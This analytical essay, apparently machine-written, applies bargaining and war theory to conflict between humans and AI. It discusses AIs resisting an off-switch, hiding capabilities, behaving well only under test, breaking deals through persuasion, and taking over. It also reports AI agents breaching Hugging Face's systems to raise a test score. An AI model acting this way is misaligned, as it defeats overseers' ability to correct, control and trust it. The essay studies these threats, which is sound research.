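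nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running comment thread, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also places an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four measures, built from a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration at all.

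### Sudden and fast shifts

Goldstein cites a 1996 paper in which Fearon argues that rational parties may still be able to avoid war when power shifts continuously. A gradual shift gives the rising side time to make concessions while the declining side can still enforce them.

Adding a round to the two-round example shows this. Suppose the humans' chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and then to 0.1, with a pot of 1 in each round. War at the start is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.92 to them. The AI can match this by giving them 0.96 in round one, 0.88 in round two and 0.08 in round three, and the humans never gain by attacking. If their chance instead falls straight from 0.8 to 0.1 after round one, peace is worth at most 1.16 to them, so they attack. An intermediate step doesn't always help, though. The humans would attack in round one if the middle value were 0.5, and in round two if it were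 0.7.

Goldstein draws on Levy for historical cases in which sudden shifts in power made war more likely, including Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955. Levy argues that speed matters partly because leaders treat a fast shift as a sign that their rival will overtake them by a wide margin. In his view, a fast shift also leaves them less time to arm, find allies or reach an accommodation, which makes force more attractive.

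Both reasons apply to humans facing fast-growing AIs. The railway and the arms sales were visible, but a new AI ability might not be, and humans cannot start a preventive war over a shift they don't notice until it is complete. A jump in ability is most dangerous when people know that one is likely but not when it will come, because they might then attack an AI that was never going to overtake them.

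### Bargains that would themselves shift power

In some disputes, the settlement itself changes who would win the next one. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground had a decisive military advantage. (The preprint names Lebanon as Israel's opponent there, but it was Syria.)

Goldstein expects two disputes between humans and AIs over concessions that would shift power between them. One is over an off-switch. An AI that humans can turn off may be unable to pursue its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and giving in would weaken it in every later negotiation. The other is over a right to self-improve. Instrumental convergence would lead AIs to want this right, and humans would want to refuse because it would shift power away from them. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even limited self-improvement would shift some power to AIs.

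A limited power shift can be an acceptable compromise, so that conclusion is too strong. In the two-round example, humans prefer some deal to war as long as their later chance of winning stays above 0.35. An off-switch can also be limited, for example by covering only some systems, expiring after a fixed time, or requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses it.

Giving the AI a larger share in advance can also help. If the AI has an even chance of winning, war is worth 0.8 to it over the two rounds. It would then accept an off-switch that left it with nothing in round two, in return for more than 0.8 of the first pot. If its current chance of winning were 0.7, war would be worth 1.12, and even the whole first pot would be too little.

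These disputes therefore resemble indivisibility, where no compromise is available, but are not quite cases of it. One commentator on Barnett's view argues that indivisibility is not a serious obstacle because AIs and humans will probably have preferences flexible enough to trade one thing for another. This is plausible for land, energy or money, but less so for an off-switch, which both sides value mainly for what it would let them do to each other later. Even a side with very flexible preferences would hesitate to trade away its means of enforcing the deal, so Goldstein is right to treat such disputes as commitment problems.

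### Capping the growth of capabilities

To limit power shifts, Goldstein proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out recursive self-improvement by restricting AI systems' ability to improve AI systems. Capabilities could still grow under a cap, which in the two-round example would only have to keep the humans' later chance of winning above 0.35.

An AI might even want such a cap. Without one, humans attack and the AI expects 0.32. With a cap that keeps the humans' later chance of winning at 0.5, the AI gets at least 0.6 in round two. A growing AI that fears a preventive attack therefore has a reason to accept slower growth. But the cap will reassure humans only if they can check that the AI is keeping to it, so hidden capabilities are a serious problem for this remedy.

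Leaders of AI companies called for something similar in 2026, though mainly to gain time for safety work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought companies might have to pace AI development. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk backed it the same day. In January, Amodei had still thought a slowdown was essentially impossible because autocracies would press ahead.

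Amodei proposes three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access so that they can verify safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

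Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The embedded evaluators matter most for Goldstein's problem because they would make it easier to check whether companies keep a promise to slow down. But companies would make that promise to each other and to the public, so it would reduce the power shift without creating any agreement with the AIs.

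A cap also needs a measure, and Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but cautioned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word, which lowers their loss per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's.

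Even a perfect measure of loss would miss part of the power shift, because companies could run many more copies of a model at the same capability or give the copies control of more money and machinery. A cap designed to prevent war would have to account for these changes too.

### Halting when both sides would gain from continuing

Humans who foresee their own decline might stop AI development instead of going to war. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. After the first period, humans can halt the transition to more capable and independent AI, which preserves the current division. If they let it continue, the two sides bargain again under new conditions. Humans halt the transition when the later agreement would leave them worse off than the current one, and they have more reason to do so when the AI's later position would be stronger.

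Suppose, using invented numbers, that halting leaves humans with 0.6 and the AI with 0.4. Continuing would produce 2 in total, but the stronger AI would leave humans only 0.3. Humans therefore halt, even though both sides would do better if the AI could bind itself to give humans 0.7 and keep 1.3. Mohseni proves that if the AI can commit in advance to a later share, humans never halt when both sides could gain from continuing. The problem also disappears if the AI cares enough about humans to leave them a large enough share without a promise.

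Halting causes much smaller losses than war in this model because the AI cannot resist it, whereas Goldstein's AIs can. Once AIs are strong enough to fight being switched off, halting development could provoke the war it was meant to avoid, so halting is most useful early.

### Whether either side could keep its word

In the exchange on Leong's post, Wei Dai suggested that the lack of a reliable way to keep the peace might be a more likely cause of war than disagreement about the odds. Both sides would have to believe that an arrangement would work, and it would have to use up less value than the war it prevented. In the two-round example, peace saves 0.4 in total, so any arrangement that uses up more than this is useless. Wei Dai also doubted that humans could tell a real assurance from a trick. AIs might break their word gradually, through scams and persuasion, which would make it hard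 for humans to say when the deal had ended.

Humans have trouble making credible promises too. Developers control much of what an AI sees, so they can fake evidence that they will keep a promise, and a later management or government may not feel bound by it. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose that developers offer payment to misaligned AIs that are still too weak to take over, in return for admitting their misalignment or doing useful safety work. The AI would usually deliver first and humans would pay later, so the deal depends on human credibility. Such an AI may still have good reason to accept, because newer models with different goals could soon replace it, which makes it a declining power too.

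AIs may be able to commit more credibly than states, because people might inspect an AI's code or test copies of it, while nobody can inspect a government's intentions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, for example by cooperating only with an exact copy of themselves. Unlike a government, a stored model also stays the same over time.

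These advantages are mostly potential. Researchers cannot yet read a neural network's intentions from its internal numbers, and an AI that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. AIs might learn to verify one another long before humans can verify them, which would help AIs unite without reassuring humans. Self-improvement also undermines the argument that a model is stable, since an AI might have changed by the time it has to keep its promise.

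Humans could instead penalize cheating. To make the AI's promise of 0.3 credible in the two-round example, they would need a penalty larger than the 0.22 it would save by cheating. The same commentator on Barnett's view suggests a dead man's switch that destroys resources if the AI breaks the deal. The AI would have to believe that the switch would work and that it could not disable the switch first. Mohseni points out that any such device must bind a party that may later be able to outthink the enforcers, and that the device's terms will reflect each side's bargaining power when they agree on them. Humans would therefore do best to build it while they can still halt the transition.

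## Limits on fighting, and trade and rights as remedies

In most wars, the two sides do much less damage to each other than they could. China and the United States fought in Korea, for example, without trying to conquer each other's territory. Goldstein distinguishes limited war, in which both sides observe some limits and often fight for better terms in a later settlement, from total war, in which each side tries to disable the other completely. His third cause of war is that humans and AIs would have few limits they could both recognise, so a war between them would tend to become total.

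### Focal points

Goldstein takes this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed that people can often coordinate without communicating. If players each silently pick a number above zero and win a prize for matching, they tend to pick 1. Matching on 7 would win the same prize, but each player expects the others to notice 1.

Schelling argued that limits in war work the same way. A coastline makes a good stopping place because both armies can see it, and an attack across the water plainly ends the arrangement. A line halfway across an island is less stable because moving it a little further is only a matter of degree. Similarly, each side refrains from using nuclear weapons and gas partly because it expects the other to do the same.

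Goldstein models the choice as a coordination game with these payoffs:

| | B fights a limited war | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| A fights a limited war | 0.4 each | A gets 0, B gets 0.3 |
| A fights a total war | A gets 0.3, B gets 0 | 0.1 each |

Each side does best by matching the other, since restraint is worth 0.4 and total war 0.3 against an opponent who holds back, while restraint is worth 0 and total war 0.1 against one who fights a total war. The outcome therefore depends on what each side expects of the other. Suppose A thinks there is a chance q that B will hold back. Restraint is then worth 0.4q to A, and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.2q. Restraint is the better choice only if q is above 0.5. Goldstein doesn't give this figure, but it follows from his payoffs. A focal point helps by making each side more than 50% confident that the other will stop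 at the same place.

### Limits with no counterpart

Schelling thought it mattered whether a limit applies to both sides, because then each side can retaliate in kind if the other crosses it. A government spares enemy cities partly to protect its own. Goldstein argues that many familiar limits would have no counterpart on the AI side. Any general-purpose AI might join the fighting, so there may be no AI civilians for humans to spare in exchange for the safety of their own. AIs may have no farms, homes or cities to lose. Biological weapons may not affect them, and nuclear weapons may not threaten them more than other weapons do, so the usual line between conventional and unconventional weapons could matter little.

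Geography also makes conflict harder to limit or prevent. Some data centres are inside human cities, where an attack on AIs could kill many people. Armies usually get weaker the further they are from home, which helps to keep distant rivals at peace, but Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for AIs. Even tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they have treated you, requires actions that both sides recognise as similar.

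Some of these differences look smaller on inspection. AIs need chips, electricity and cooling, which all depend on equipment at physical sites, and humans need electricity too. A mutual ban on attacking power stations would protect something both sides value. Goldstein doesn't propose this limit, and he may be underestimating how many such limits the two sides could find.

### Whether missing limits would start a war

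A lack of focal points better explains why a war would escalate than why it would start. The bargaining range widens with the damage a war would do, so two sides that expected a total war would have more acceptable deals to choose from than two sides that expected a limited one.

The prospect of total war can also deter a preventive attack. In the two-round example from the previous section, humans attack because war is worth 1.28 to them and peace at most 1.08. If war destroyed three-fifths of the resources instead of one-fifth, war would be worth 0.64 and peace up to 1.04. Goldstein draws neither conclusion, but both follow from the model if the two sides foresee how destructive the war would be.

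A minor clash or a mistaken attack could grow into a war that neither side foresaw or would have chosen. Goldstein notes that AIs' speed may force humans into hurried decisions, which are more often wrong. The model also treats destruction as a loss from a common pot, while a real war could hurt one side much more. Suppose each side is equally likely to win, and total war would do damage worth 2% of the pot to the AI and 50% to humans. The AI would then accept any share above 48%, and humans any share above nothing. Peace would be easy to reach, but humans could end up with very little.

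Humans and AIs could also talk, so they should depend less on focal points. AIs that have learned from human writing would know about borders, civilians and the Geneva Conventions, even if they had no borders or civilians of their own. These are inferences, and in Goldstein's game a promise of restraint is weak evidence, because a side planning total war would make it too. That side gets 0.3 if it persuades the other to hold back and 0.1 if it doesn't. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about games of the same kind in 1990. Talk is most useful when the two sides can check that what they agreed on is being done.

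### Territory, price lists and political rights

Goldstein mostly proposes to remedy missing focal points by making AIs more like humans. He suggests that humans could separate civilian AIs from military ones, give AIs physical bodies, or set aside a territory for them, such as Antarctica. He also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 suggested publishing "price lists" of retaliation. Humans might match each of their cities with a computing cluster that they would destroy if AIs destroyed the city.

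A price list deters AIs only if they value what they would lose. An AI with copies elsewhere might care little about losing one cluster, so the list would have to name things that are hard to replace, such as chip factories. Separating civilian from military AIs is also difficult, since the same model could switch between the two roles in seconds.

An AI territory would let both sides fight over a border instead of inside human cities. But it could also make humans more willing to start a war, because they could attack AIs without killing their own people. Nuclear strategists describe a related problem, the stability-instability paradox, in which two sides have less reason to avoid a war if they are confident it will stay small. A territory with its own power and computing would also strengthen AIs, which works against the limits on growth that Goldstein recommends elsewhere.

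Some of Goldstein's political remedies would make it harder for AIs to act together, such as building them with varied designs or giving them political and legal rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries instead of with other AIs. He also suggests that strong states commit to stopping an AI revolution in a weak one. Another proposal is a democratic AI state, but a government would have to choose between founding an AI state and preventing one.

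Political rights could also reduce the fear and contempt that contribute to ethnic wars. Goldstein worries that leaders might scapegoat AIs that had taken people's jobs. Voting would be hard to arrange, though, because an AI that can copy itself could outvote everyone else unless the law limited votes per copy.

### Democracy and trade as causes of peace

Goldstein cites the democratic peace, the finding that democracies almost never fight one another, in support of a democratic AI government. The pattern is well established. In 2021 the political scientists Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that a hidden factor would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to explain the pattern away.

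The reason for the pattern is less certain, and it affects whether the pattern would extend to AIs. It might if democracies keep the peace because open politics makes their promises and threats easier to believe. But if the reason is that voters fear dying in a war, the effect might not extend to AIs that can restore themselves from backups. The effect is also doubtful for a newly democratic AI state, which would have no established institutions. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder, whose work is in Goldstein's bibliography, argue that countries with weak institutions are especially prone to war while they are becoming democratic.

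Goldstein relies on the hypothesis that countries avoid fighting their trading partners because war would interrupt the trade, but the evidence for this is mixed. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig studied conflicts between 1950 and 2000 and reported in 2008 that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other. But countries that traded more with the rest of the world were more likely to fight, because they depended less on any one partner. AIs that could buy what they needed from other AIs would similarly depend less on trade with humans.

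Dale Copeland argued in a 2015 book that trade restrains a dependent country only while it expects the trade to continue, and that it may attack if it expects to be cut off. If humans came to depend on trade with AIs and then saw that AIs would soon stop needing them, that dependence could give humans another motive for a preventive war.

### Rights to contract and own property

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib develop the case for trade together. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can, because these rights would make humans safer. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

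They start from a prisoner's dilemma. Under current law an AI is its developer's property, and the developer has a strong incentive to shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals only partly match its own. An AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. The AI has an equally strong reason to resist. Each side therefore does better by disabling the other, although both would prefer peace.

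Suppose, for illustration, that mutual peace is worth 2 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 3 and leaves it with 0. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (3 rather than 2) or attacks (1 rather than 0). This is a bleaker starting point than the bargaining model, because the two sides cannot negotiate over how to divide what is at stake.

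Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler legal changes. Punishing AIs for bad behaviour would add little deterrence, because a misaligned AI already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down would help AIs mainly at humans' expense, so humans would have a reason to withdraw it later, and AIs would therefore have a reason to doubt that it would last.

Contracts can benefit both sides. For example, humans might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue, so the proposal relies on billions of ordinary exchanges that together make peace more valuable than victory.

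If future trade adds 4 to each side's payoff from mutual peace in the invented game, a side facing a peaceful opponent gets 6 by staying peaceful and 3 by attacking. Mutual attack is still stable, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game like the one Goldstein uses for limited war. Each side does better by staying peaceful if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to do the same. If the gains from trade fell to 1 or less, attacking would again be at least as good as peace whatever the other side did.

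In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) supports the proposal with the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. If its abilities were roughly human, stealing could get it shut down, whereas property rights would let it buy paperclips openly. A commenter replied that the AI could get even more paperclips by owning property and also committing crimes it expected to get away with. Rights remove some of an AI's reasons to deceive humans, but it would still look for ways around the remaining rules.

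The larger limitation, which Salib and Goldstein state themselves, is that their argument excludes the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans", in a passage Mohseni quotes. They expect AIs to reach that point later than many people think, because humans could keep a comparative advantage, meaning that AIs would still benefit from leaving some tasks to humans even if AIs did every task better.

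AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, presents a version that doesn't depend on AIs needing human work. Assadi imagines humans living off land and shares while AIs do all the work. The AIs would still respect human property, because each would expect newer models to make it obsolete and would fear that if humans lost everything, it would be next. Assadi compares this to the United States, where the other 49 states could change the constitution and divide up Alaska's wealth, but doing so would make everyone's property less safe.

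The host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could choose to take property only from those who produce nothing, so AIs that are still useful would have little to fear. Assadi answered that those AIs would later become useless themselves. The argument therefore depends on AI progress continuing after humans are obsolete, or on AIs wanting to retire. It also assumes that AIs could not agree to a rule that excluded only humans, though the line between humans and AIs might be easy to draw.

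### What a settlement would leave humans

Even if humans and AIs kept the peace, humans might get very little from it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues against the idea that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. An AI collecting all the Sun's energy would give up about 0.000000045% of it by letting sunlight reach Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, a tiny amount that Arnault still has no reason to pay.

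Trade doesn't guarantee the payment either. Yudkowsky gives an example in which a country that makes both hot dogs and buns faster than its neighbour still saves an hour of work by trading with it, while the neighbour saves five. But the example assumes that both countries keep their land and workers, and the stronger one might gain more by taking the land. charlesd353, in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, adds that comparative advantage determines who should do which job but doesn't ensure a living wage. Europe's horse population, for example, has fallen by 90% since 1890.

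Yudkowsky's AIs are far above the human-level range that Goldstein studies, and Arnault risks nothing by refusing. But an AI that might lose a war, or suffer losses in winning it, has a reason to make concessions. The commentator on Barnett's view who suggested a dead man's switch argues that humans still can't bargain for more than the AI would lose by defeating them. In the bargaining model, the most an AI with chance p of winning would leave humans is 1 − p(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the pot that war would destroy. If the AI is certain to win, this equals d. If it has a 90% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, the maximum is 28% of the pot. This is more than a fifth because the AI would also give up something to avoid the risk of losing.

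The same commentator doubts that the ceiling would leave humans enough to live on. Housing everyone at Bangladesh's population density would take about 4% of the world's land, not counting farms, and an expanding AI might want Earth's resources most in its early years. *Agenda* describes an AI that demands 99.9% of the reachable universe and leaves humans the remaining 0.1%. The paper treats this deal as proof that alignment has failed, but still much better than a fight humans would almost certainly lose. That 0.1% could be worth far more than all of Earth, so a percentage means little without knowing the total being divided.

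Barnett is more hopeful, arguing that as humans lose influence, AIs could harm them more easily but would have less reason to, just as modern governments seldom see hunter-gatherers as obstacles. Barnett accepts that people destroy wild animals' habitats without meaning to harm them, but thinks humans would be safer because they can negotiate, make agreements and perhaps upgrade themselves. The same commenter replied that a negotiated settlement can amount to extortion, and that as humans become weaker, the offer could shrink to a painless death in return for not resisting, which would still be better for both sides than war. Barnett answered that AI would create so much wealth that even extortion wouldn't leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed.

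### When exchange stops being enough

Mohseni's model offers a test of that last claim. Before AI, humans have all the resources. AI then makes each unit of resources that humans hold s times as productive, so humans need only a 1/s share to be as well off as before. If s is 4, they need a quarter of the resources.

The AI in this example does not care about humans and gives them resources only to keep their help. Let θ be its independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without them. If it could produce 100 with all the resources and human help, it could produce 100θ alone. If it leaves humans a share x of the resources and keeps their help, it produces 100(1 − x). The AI is better off than it would be alone only if x is less than 1 − θ, and humans are better off than they would be without the AI only if x is more than 0.25. Both conditions can hold only if θ is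 below 0.75.

| AI's independence (θ) | AI's output alone | AI's output if humans get 0.25 | Can exchange benefit both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60 | 75 | yes, if humans get 0.25 to 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 75 | no |
| 0.90 | 90 | 75 | no |

The AI's capability doesn't affect the threshold, because greater capability raises output with and without humans by the same factor. The example also assumes that a quarter of the resources is enough to sustain the human workers, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on. If they needed 40%, the threshold would fall to 0.60. A result below the threshold doesn't guarantee that humans benefit. An AI with strong bargaining power may give humans only enough to keep them working, which could be less than they had before AI.

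This partly supports Barnett's optimism about growth. If AI made resources in human hands 20 times as productive, humans would need only 5%. Trade could then benefit both sides until the AI was 95% independent, as long as 5% was also enough to keep human production going. But no amount of growth helps once the AI is fully independent, because it then loses by leaving any resources to humans. Mohseni accepts that humans could keep what they had if the AI didn't want their resources, but doubts that this would hold for an AI that could always use more resources to pursue its goals.

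If an AI doesn't care about humans or depend on them at all, they can bargain only with the damage they could do. Such an AI would agree to leave them the quarter of all resources they need only if it would lose more than a quarter of its potential output when bargaining broke down. Assadi can be read as identifying one source of such a loss, the harm that seizing human property would do to the AIs' own economy. That harm would have to be very large to protect a quarter of all resources, but a smaller harm could protect humans who needed only 1%. Laws could also impose losses, but Mohseni points out that once humans can't enforce those laws themselves, their safety depends on the AIs that enforce them.
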